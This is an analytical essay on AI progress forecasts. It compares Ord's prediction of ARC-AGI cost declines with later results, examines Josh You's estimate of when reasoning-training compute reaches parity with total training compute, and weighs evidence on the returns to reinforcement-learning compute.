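Nobody could repeat the run, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. It was smaller and used less computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That 82% isn't comparable to the preview's result, because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first. The two versions differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the lower scores which difference mattered most.

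ARC Prize saw the result as a breakthrough in how models handle unfamiliar tasks, and argued that GPT-4 could not have reached the same score with any amount of extra compute. This is compatible with Ord's complaint, because training had given o3 an ability that GPT-4 lacked, and OpenAI then used a great deal of compute to get as much as possible out of it.

### Ord's five-year forecast

Ord's estimate starts from the first set of prices and has three steps:

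1. The larger run cost about $3,000 per task, and an untrained person would do the task for about $3, so the cost had to fall by a factor of 1,000.
2. Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, while computation itself got about 1.4 times cheaper. Together, these lower the cost by a factor of 3 × 1.4, or about 4, each year.
3. Five years at that rate give 4^5, or 1,024, which closes the gap.

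The general formula is

years = log(cost gap) / log(yearly fall in cost)

By this reasoning, OpenAI had shown the performance that should be available for the price of a human worker in 2030, and people were wrong to read it as three months of progress since o1. Ord acknowledged that Epoch AI's threefold rate was imprecise and that it described savings in training, which might be larger or smaller than those in inference. Algorithms might also run out of room for improvement, though Ord guessed that more than a factor of 1,000 remained. Allowing for all this, Ord's best guess was that AI systems would score above 88% at human-level cost in less than six years.

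The confusion over o3's price has little effect on how long the gap takes to close. With o3 at $4,560 and human labour at ARC Prize's figure of $5, the gap is 912-fold and takes 4.9 years to close. At o1-pro's price, the gap is about 6,800-fold and takes 6.4 years. The yearly rate of cost decline matters more, since a tenfold annual fall would close a 1,000-fold gap in three years. ARC Prize expected costs to fall "quite dramatically" over the following months and years, but gave no rate.

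### How fast the price fell

In December 2025, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, as Willison reported. ARC Prize called this an efficiency improvement of about 390 times in one year, based on o3-pro's price for the o3 run. The improvement would be about 290 times with the original price and about 2,900 times with o1-pro's. Even a 290-fold improvement would have taken four years at Ord's rate.

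GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice as much as a person, but by the end of July 2026 the cheapest systems no longer did. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, this small, freely downloadable model from DeepSeek scored 89.0% at $0.02 per task. The table compares these prices with a price that starts at $4,560 and falls fourfold each year.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task | Cost expected at fourfold a year | Cost ratio to a $5 human |
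|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | $4,560 | 912 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | $1,140 | 2.3 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | about $490 | 0.004 |

The price fell by a factor of about 228,000 in 19 months. It dropped below the cost of human labour between December 2025 and July 2026, no more than 18 months after Ord made the forecast. That was within Ord's outer limit of six years, but the central estimate of five years was about three and a half years too long.

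Scores this high have also become common. In ARC Prize's *Results*, 28 of the 37 models with an ARC-AGI-1 score between June and 20 November 2026 scored above 87.5%, and the best reached 98.5%.

### Why the forecast was too slow

Willison (2026) reports in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* that DeepSeek charges $0.27 per million output tokens for the model. At that price, two cents buys roughly 74,000 tokens, compared with the 57 million that o3 used on each puzzle. The newer model therefore used nearly 800 times fewer tokens, and each token cost about 300 times less. It solves a puzzle with not much more text than o3 wrote in one of its 1,024 attempts.

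Ord's fourfold rate did not account for this kind of saving. When a model gets better at a hard puzzle, the number of attempts it needs can fall sharply. By the formula for repeated attempts, raising the success rate per attempt from 1% to 50% cuts the number needed for a 90% chance of a solution from 230 to 4. A result that depends on a thousand attempts is therefore likely to become cheap very quickly once a somewhat better model is available.

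Measuring from the expensive run exaggerates the fall in cost, because that run was an extreme starting point. But the fall is also steep when measured from the smaller o3 run, which reached 75.7% at $26 per task. DeepSeek's model beats that score at $0.02 per task, about 1,300 times less. Over 19 months, this is a fall of roughly 90-fold a year, still far above the rate Ord assumed.

Costs may be unusually easy to cut on ARC-AGI-1. When ARC Prize tested o3, a large ensemble of low-compute entries from its own competition could already score 81% on a private set of puzzles. These were purpose-built systems, so reaching a high score cheaply did not require a general model as capable as o3. Developers have since had good reason to train for the benchmark, because OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC-AGI results for their models in 2025, according to an ARC Prize post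 from that December reproduced by Longterm Wiki. ARC Prize keeps its evaluation puzzles private, which makes it hard for developers to train on the answers but doesn't stop them from training on similar puzzles. Costs on ARC-AGI-1 have fallen much faster than the five- to tenfold a year that Epoch AI estimates for AI capabilities in general, so it would be unwise to assume the same rate for other work.

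### The same test on harder puzzles

In March 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but uses rules that are harder to work out. The o3 that OpenAI released a month later scored under 3% at low and medium effort. ARC Prize's results from the following year show that the price fell steeply on ARC-AGI-2 too.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
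| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

DeepSeek's model beat Poetiq's score at a 750th of the cost within about eight months. Poetiq had wrapped Google's model in a refinement loop, which *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes as improving a program step by step for each task. The loop was expensive, so this comparison also starts from a high cost. DeepSeek's model cost a 55th as much as Claude Opus 4.5, which needed no such loop, and scored 24 points higher. Even that is a much faster fall in cost than Ord's rate, which would have reduced the cost by a factor of about 2.5 over the same period.

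Extra reasoning also still helped on the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Moving DeepSeek's model from its lowest effort setting to its highest raised its score there from 46% to 61.4%, compared with a rise from 84% to 89% on ARC-AGI-1.

Results from ARC Prize's competition, which limits the compute that entries can use, support the same conclusion. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% a year later. But specialised systems' gains may come from methods that work only on these puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* mentions this objection to a later version of Poetiq's system.

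ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a different kind of test, in which an agent enters a small turn-based game without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. By early September, GPT-6 had reached 99.95%. Scores rose too abruptly to show how the cost of a given score changed over time, but ARC Prize published what the runs cost.

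These costs follow a different pattern from o3's. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090, and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. With more reasoning, the model finished the games in fewer moves, so it made fewer calls and used fewer tokens overall. Changing the harness, the software that connects the model to the game, reduced the cost further. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, the model scored 98.6% at maximum effort for $17,332.

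Inexpensive models have not yet caught up on ARC-AGI-3. In October 2026, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same three tests. The abilities that help these models with static puzzles may not carry over to exploring a game. But it may be too early to tell, because GPT-6 came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only in September, and the two-cent match for o3's result on ARC-AGI-1 came 19 months after the original run.

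## When does reasoning training catch up with total training compute?

The cost of matching o3 on ARC-AGI-1 fell so fast partly because newer models needed far fewer tokens per puzzle. How long training can keep producing such improvements depends partly on how quickly developers can increase the compute they use for it. In May 2025, Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that compute for reasoning training could keep growing tenfold every few months for perhaps another year. By then it would have caught up with total training compute, and could grow only about as fast as the total, roughly fourfold a year. This is a forecast of slower growth in an input, measured in FLOP.

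### Estimating the starting point

OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for the reasoning training of o1 or o3, so You relied on a chart from the company's o3 livestream. The chart plotted AIME scores against training compute and showed the final o3 with ten times o1's compute. The presenters didn't explain what kind of compute the axis showed, but You had good reason to think it was reasoning training alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%. A model trained with so little compute in total, including pretraining, would probably have failed at competition mathematics. Because o3 came out four months after o1, You estimated that reasoning training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months.

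The chart gave only a ratio, so You looked for absolute figures in models whose developers had published more.

| Model | Compute for reinforcement learning | Share of the base model's pretraining compute | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% | About 2 trillion generated tokens, costing roughly $1 million |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% | 140,000 hours on H100 chips |
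| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 FLOP | under 0.01% | Number and likely length of practice answers |

The estimate for Nvidia's model is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 140,000 hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour, the chip's peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and an assumed utilisation of 30%.

Josh You chose DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline because its benchmark scores were close to o1's. The other two models also scored well, but their developers had first trained them on worked solutions from existing reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Even DeepSeek-R1 may not be a good basis for estimating o1's training, since o1 was probably a larger model and therefore more expensive to train. Dario Amodei's remark in January 2025 that spending on reasoning training was still small also suggested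 that the reasoning training for o1 and o3 was far smaller than the largest training runs.

### Working out the date

The largest training runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP, so the gap was

log10(10^26 / (6 × 10^23)) ≈ 2.2 orders of magnitude

Total training compute keeps growing while reasoning training catches up. Fourfold growth a year is 0.6 orders of magnitude, or 0.05 a month. If reasoning training grows tenfold every m months, it gains 1/m orders of magnitude a month, and therefore

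months to convergence = gap / (1/m − 0.05)

With m = 4, the gap narrows by 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2 a month and closes in about 11 months. Reasoning training would then take roughly 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 600 times as much as DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training. The table gives results for other growth rates and for starting points ten times lower or higher.

| Reasoning compute at the start | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
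|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.2 | 11 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP (DeepSeek-R1) | 2.2 | 8 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.2 | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The middle row gives dates from January to August 2026 if the count starts in May 2025. If o1 used as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, the count should start with o1's release in December 2024, which moves the dates to between August 2025 and March 2026. You's summary was that reasoning training and total training compute would probably converge "by 2026".

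A tenfold error in the starting estimate of reasoning training compute would move the catch-up date by only four to seven months. The growth rate matters much more, and Josh You had to infer it from a single pair of OpenAI models. If reasoning training compute grew tenfold a year, catching up with total training compute would take more than five years.

The 2.2 orders of magnitude also combine two gaps. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as its pretraining, a gap of only 0.7 orders of magnitude. The other 1.5 is the difference between DeepSeek's pretraining run and the largest runs elsewhere. A company that already had enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP run could close the second gap quickly if it had suitable problems to train on.

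### What You expected after convergence

Reasoning training compute that grows tenfold every four months grows by three orders of magnitude a year. Once it catches up with total training compute, growth would slow to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. If returns to reasoning training are log-linear, gains from extra compute would then come at about a fifth of their earlier pace. Josh You thought log-linear returns were plausible because OpenAI's and DeepSeek's charts looked log-linear, but knew of no rigorous study. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has since reported long, log-linear improvement from its own reinforcement learning.

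Josh You wrote that progress in reasoning models "may" slow down once reasoning training catches up with total training compute, but that better data or algorithms could keep it going. Josh You also thought it very likely that o3 was not at the ceiling in either scale or capabilities.

Compute for reasoning training could also stop growing before it catches up with total training compute. Even with chips to spare, developers might not be able to find, write or generate enough varied problems with checkable answers. Experiments are another possible limit, because a company may run many of them to find out which problems and reward methods work. If these experiments always use much more compute than the final run, reasoning training might not scale as far as the forecast assumes. Josh You later told Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that the large companies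 were putting a lot of compute into experiments.

It was also unclear how well reasoning training would transfer beyond mathematics and coding. The degree of transfer affects what gains the extra compute produces, but not necessarily when reasoning training catches up with total training compute.

### Grok 4 reached parity within two months

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart that showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) called this a first in the industry. xAI said that trends it saw while training Grok 3 Reasoning suggested it could scale up reinforcement learning significantly, and that it had done so on its 200,000-GPU cluster.

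The company also said that Grok 4's reinforcement learning took ten times as much compute as Grok 3's, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. The chart showed the same amount of pretraining for both models, so Grok 3's reinforcement learning must have used about 10% as much compute as its pretraining. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so the tenfold increase took five months, which is at the slow end of You's range. xAI still reached parity earlier than the central estimate because its reinforcement learning compute had to grow only tenfold.

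xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba said that Grok 4 had used ten times more compute for reinforcement learning than any rival model, as R&D World reported. If so, the other companies were still at least an order of magnitude behind, and at tenfold every four months would have needed about four more months to reach Grok 4's level. But Ba was promoting a product and presumably didn't have competitors' figures.

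The date hardly depends on whether the chart measured FLOP or time on the chips. At the midpoints of the utilisation ranges that Epoch AI assumes, reinforcement learning performs half as many operations as pretraining in the same chip time. Growth of tenfold every five months would make up that factor of two in about six weeks.

Independent estimates don't settle whether Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. If Grok 4 repeated Grok 3's pretraining, that leaves about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. If the two stages had used equal compute, the total would be around 9 × 10^26. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 estimates rest largely on public statements from xAI, which are "often vague". It estimates that the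 whole training run cost $490 million. If half the chip time went to reinforcement learning, that stage cost about $245 million, compared with roughly $1 million for DeepSeek-R1's.

### Evidence from other developers

A month before Grok 4's launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. In January 2026, its analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that increases in reinforcement learning compute were producing major gains and that the labs were concentrating on scaling it. Neither report gives reinforcement learning's share of total training compute for a particular model.

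The clearest later claim of a share above one half concerns Composer 1.5, a coding model from Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning used more compute than pretraining the base model. Digital Applied is a marketing agency, and a specialised model is weak evidence about general ones, especially if its base took little compute to train. The newsletter Signal to Noise put post-training's share at 80% at frontier developers in early 2026. Post-training includes work on tone and safety, so even a correct figure would overstate the share of reasoning training.

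Two other reports point in the same direction but measure something else. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026. This describes only one supplier's work, and could be true even if pretraining still used most of the chips. In November, Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compared the growing resources needed for frontier post-training with pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was moving out of reach for most researchers.

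Better pretraining can't explain most of the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models next to their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, while their AECI scores rose from 127 to 142.5 and then 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. However, the scores don't measure how much compute the training after pretraining took, and they include the benefit of longer reasoning when the models answered.

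### The ceiling did not rise steadily

Josh You assumed that total training compute would keep growing about fourfold a year, but not all developers have followed that trend. OpenAI increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full GPT generation before GPT-5, which Epoch AI describes as an exception. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Fourfold growth from that level would have produced a run of about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, though a company may have done one that large without disclosing it.

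Anthropic's figures are further from the trend. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Grok 3 had passed that level in February 2025, and Epoch AI had extrapolated that about 30 notable models would do so by the start of 2027.

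Reasoning training catches up sooner if the limit on total training compute is lower. If reinforcement learning took half of a 10^26 FLOP run, it would use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 80 times as much as DeepSeek-R1 used. Growing tenfold every four months from DeepSeek-R1's level, it would reach that amount in less than eight months. Anthropic has not published the split, so this is only an illustration. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the models' low training compute and, 机器之心 reports, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. That would weaken the link between the end of compute growth and a slowdown in capabilities, a link You had also treated as uncertain.

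Company budgets, by contrast, have grown at about the rate You expected for training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These totals include the compute used to serve customers, but they suggest that both companies could afford to expand reasoning training several-fold a year after convergence. Pretraining may compete for the same money. Transformer reported that Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said on social media that pretraining was "waiting for reasoning to catch up". OpenAI's published model losses fit that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little pretraining progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards.

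### How much outsiders can check

Only xAI's chart directly supports convergence at a frontier developer, and it shows a ratio but not how xAI measured it. Researchers sometimes estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but Epoch AI says this doesn't work for models such as o1, because extra inference compute also raises their scores. Pretraining losses don't help either, because companies measure them before reinforcement learning begins.

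The predicted drop to fourfold annual growth is harder to check than the date of parity. Checking it would require comparable figures for several successive models from one company, including at least two after parity. xAI's statements about Grok 3 and Grok 4 cover only the period of rapid growth.

Public capability scores give a mixed picture. On AECI, OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, they gained 27.4 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year. Anthropic's gains sped up, from about 16 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than 20 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. The length of tasks that AI agents can complete also kept growing. Nobody outside these companies knows when, or whether, their reasoning training reached parity, and their pretraining improved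 over the same period, so neither OpenAI's slowdown nor Anthropic's speed-up is a reliable test of You's suggestion.

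## How much improvement does further reasoning training buy?

While reasoning training used only a small share of total training compute, a developer could scale it up tenfold at little cost. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, each further increase is expensive. Ord argued in October 2025 that the gains would soon not be worth the expense, and published a fuller version of the argument a month later as *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He forecast that the amount of reasoning training worth buying would level off. He also expected AI progress to slow, but that was not his main claim.

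### The exchange rate in OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted AIME accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and, separately, against inference compute. Both charts had a logarithmic compute axis covering about a hundredfold range. Over that range, extra inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while extra training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

That is 30 points per tenfold increase for inference and about 16 for training. Ord rounds the second figure to half of the first, or 15 points. Climbing from 20% to 80% by training alone then takes 60 / 15 = 4 tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute, whereas inference needs only 100 times. In general,

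equivalent increase in inference = √(increase in reasoning training)

so ten times the training is worth about three times the inference. The rounding matters a little. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, the climb would take about 4,300 times the training compute.

Ord checked the rule against later OpenAI models. The o3 launch chart covers three orders of magnitude of training for o1 and one more for o3. The score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase in training. This agrees well with the first chart, although most of the range again comes from o1, and the benchmark is another version of AIME.

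The other checks compare token use. OpenAI had given o3 about ten times as much reasoning training as o1, so by the square-root rule o3 should have needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, and it did. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. That would fit another tenfold increase in training, but OpenAI had not disclosed one, so this comparison can't really test the rule. Successive models also differ in other ways, so crediting every improvement to reasoning training would overstate its effect. Epoch AI thought it quite possible, for example, that o3 started from a newer base model than o1.

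### From ten thousand to a million

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. To estimate how much more reinforcement learning would produce a jump of that size, Ord used two older studies, one of board games and one by Epoch AI. Both found that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes roughly a thousandfold increase in inference. Ord then applied the square-root rule in reverse to estimate that matching this increase in inference would take 1,000², or a million, times more reinforcement learning compute.

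| What the developer scales up | Increase needed for one GPT-sized jump | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 times | 2 |
| Inference | 1,000 times | 3 |
| Reasoning training | 1,000,000 times | 6 |

Ord calls this an educated guess, and it is much less certain than the 10,000-to-100 rule. The older studies date from 2021 and 2023, before reasoning models existed, and squaring their result also squares any error in it. If 300 times the inference were enough, instead of 1,000, the estimate would fall from a million to 90,000.

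Taken at face value, the estimate rules out a jump as large as the one between GPT generations from reinforcement learning alone. A million times Grok 4's training compute would require a million data centres the size of xAI's, which has 200,000 chips, and as much electricity as the world generates in five years.

### The bill for another tenfold increase

If pretraining uses compute P and reasoning training uses compute R, making R ten times larger multiplies total training compute by (P + 10R) / (P + R).

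| Reasoning training as a share of pretraining, before the increase | Effect of a tenfold increase on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord suggests that the step from o1 to o3 may have resembled the first row. With about 9% more training compute, OpenAI would have got the same benefit as from tripling the tokens in every answer, which is very worthwhile for a company with many customers. The third row applies when reasoning training already uses as much compute as pre-training, a point xAI's chart suggested it had reached with Grok 4.

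By Ord's figures, one more tenfold increase could be worthwhile even at parity. Suppose a developer at parity spends T on training a model, half of it on reasoning, and D on running it. Ten times more reasoning training adds 4.5T. Getting the same gain from longer answers would multiply the running cost by about 3.2, adding 2.2D. If customers want the better answers, the training is cheaper as long as D is more than about twice T. A second tenfold increase would add another 45T, and would be cheaper than longer answers only if running costs were more than about 21 times the original training budget.

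Ord's forecast changed in a similar direction. In the October essay, Ord allowed for one further jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, from 10 times more reinforcement learning. In the November preprint, Ord allowed for "another jump or two", from 10 or 100 times more. Ord also wrote in the essay that we "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but changed this to "may be losing" in the preprint. In a discussion of the essay, Ord said the original line came across more strongly than intended.

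The forecast also assumed that pretraining had stalled, leaving inference as the only compute worth scaling. That was reasonable in late 2025, but Cotra and Denain have calculated that OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen much faster since early 2026. Outsiders still don't know how much reasoning training the newest models received, so they can't tell from the models' progress how much another tenfold increase in that training helped.

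### Better answers or longer ones?

Ord's case rests partly on comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6. Ord fitted a straight line to Sonnet 3.7's scores to compare the two models on outputs of equal length. He attributed 82% of the gain on the hardest MATH problems to longer reasoning, 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on the mock AIME. The AIME figure is probably too high, because a straight line fits badly near the limits of the scale. S-shaped curves gave training a larger share of the AIME gain, but still much less than longer reasoning.

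Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who had arrived at an even split, also measured the gain by how much more pretraining the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model. They estimated this from a curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute, fitted to a family of models. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1. For the Claude pair, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from 1 to 100. They expected returns to reasoning to stay high for at least another year. Ord's shares are still the better guide to how much of the gain requires extra compute for every answer, because Ho and Berg's even split counts some of the benefit of longer answers as a benefit of training.

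A commenter on Ord's essay objected that the exchange rate misses the main purpose of reasoning training, which is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. The commenter argued that a model without this training might never catch up, even with 100 times the tokens. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that customers then need to pay for that reasoning to get most of the benefit. Epoch AI later accepted that inference is often the cheaper option for tasks a model can already solve, and that harder tasks tend to need more steps, but noted that training also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of inference would have solved before.

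Ord's percentages describe the first round of reasoning training, and the split may differ in later rounds. OpenAI entered a specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this system generated 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem and scored 213 points with the 50 submissions the rules allowed. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. A later o3 model, trained with far more reinforcement learning, scored 396 with 50 submissions chosen from about 1,000 candidates per problem. Further training had replaced the hand-built system for choosing submissions and much of the sampling, although OpenAI didn't say how long each attempt was.

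Training can also shorten the reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with a penalty for long thinking. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its answers again to reach higher scores. Ord called the split between successive generations of reasoning models the more important question, and nobody has published the data to answer it.

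### How much a model can learn from a pass or a fail

Ord had already proposed a reason for poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model gets information from every token. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it typically gets about 3 bits per token. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt is. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt, and less than a millionth of a bit per token for an agent that writes a million tokens before being graded.

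The full bit is available only when the model has an even chance of success. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information is

−p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at p = 0.01. Problems that are much too hard or too easy therefore waste most of the compute spent on them.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a solution worked is nearly always useful, whereas knowing the exact wording of a hasty web forum comment is not. Grading partial success could also supply more than one bit. Ord guessed that reinforcement learning would still produce great depth in the skills developers train for, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that larger pretraining runs had brought.

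The argument also doesn't explain the slope of OpenAI's chart. As another commenter pointed out, if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute to learn the same amount, its curve would move to the right without getting flatter. The curve would flatten only if that multiple grew during training. Ord accepted this and suggested that longer answers could be responsible. DeepSeek-R1's answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If the compute per step grows the same way, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. Gains that rise with the logarithm of the number of steps would then rise half as fast with compute.

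The commenter thought the effect was real but smaller than Ord estimated, and expected better training data to reduce it. In Ord's million-fold estimate, reinforcement learning must be scaled up by three times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining for the same gain. The commenter guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many, so a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more reasoning training. Length penalties like Meta's might also help, since they stop each step from needing steadily more compute.

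### Epoch AI's doubts about the data

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied that the 10,000-fold figure deserved "a grain of salt", because the slopes come from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers, and such trends often depend on details that only the developer knows. The preprint reproduces a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked, which confirms the hundredfold range and partly resolves the problem with the axes. But the figure still relies on a few points from one company and mostly one competition.

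Epoch AI's more important objection was that the charts were out of date. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, reinforcement learning cost so little that the company had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI thought that better algorithms, and especially better and more varied training problems, had probably steepened the curve since then. It cited ScaleRL, a newer training method with a curve more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. That comparison was run at a much smaller scale than o1's or o3's training, so it shows only that the algorithm can make a large difference.

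If OpenAI's training slope were twice as steep, each tenfold increase in training compute would add 30 points, the same as a tenfold increase in inference compute. The estimated increase in training compute needed for a GPT-sized jump would then drop from a millionfold to a thousandfold. That is still a large increase, but Ord's conclusion depends heavily on the training slope, which can change.

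### S-shaped curves for reasoning training

ScaleRL comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which is still the largest public study of the question among those discussed here. They described the pass rate R after training compute C with the formula

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain. B sets how steep the rise is. Khatri and colleagues call it efficiency because a model with a higher B needs less extra compute to get through the middle of the curve.

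A hypothetical model illustrates the effects of A and B. It starts at 20% and reaches the midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour).

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 60%, B = 1 | Ceiling 60%, B = 2 | Ceiling 70%, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 20.4% | 24.5% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 59.6% | 65.5% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 60.0% | 69.5% |

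Between 100 and 10,000 GPU-hours, the first column rises by 16.4 points per tenfold increase, about as fast as in o1's training chart. The next tenfold increase adds only 3.2 points, a slowdown that would be hard to predict from the earlier range alone. Doubling B makes the curve steeper but also makes it level off sooner, so a steep slope is not evidence that training can go further, which would require a higher ceiling.

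Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments, most of them with an 8-billion-parameter model and 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of the problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They fitted the curves to these scores, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable.

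Scores early in a run predicted later scores well. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the scores up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, the fit used the first 16,000 GPU-hours and the prediction extended to 45,000. In three repeats of the same smaller run, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points.

These are good results, but the forecasts reached only two to three times beyond the data, while Ord and Epoch AI disagree about the next factor of 10 or 100. The longest run also used only about as many GPU-hours as the training of DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1-Zero, though on faster chips.

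### What raised the ceiling

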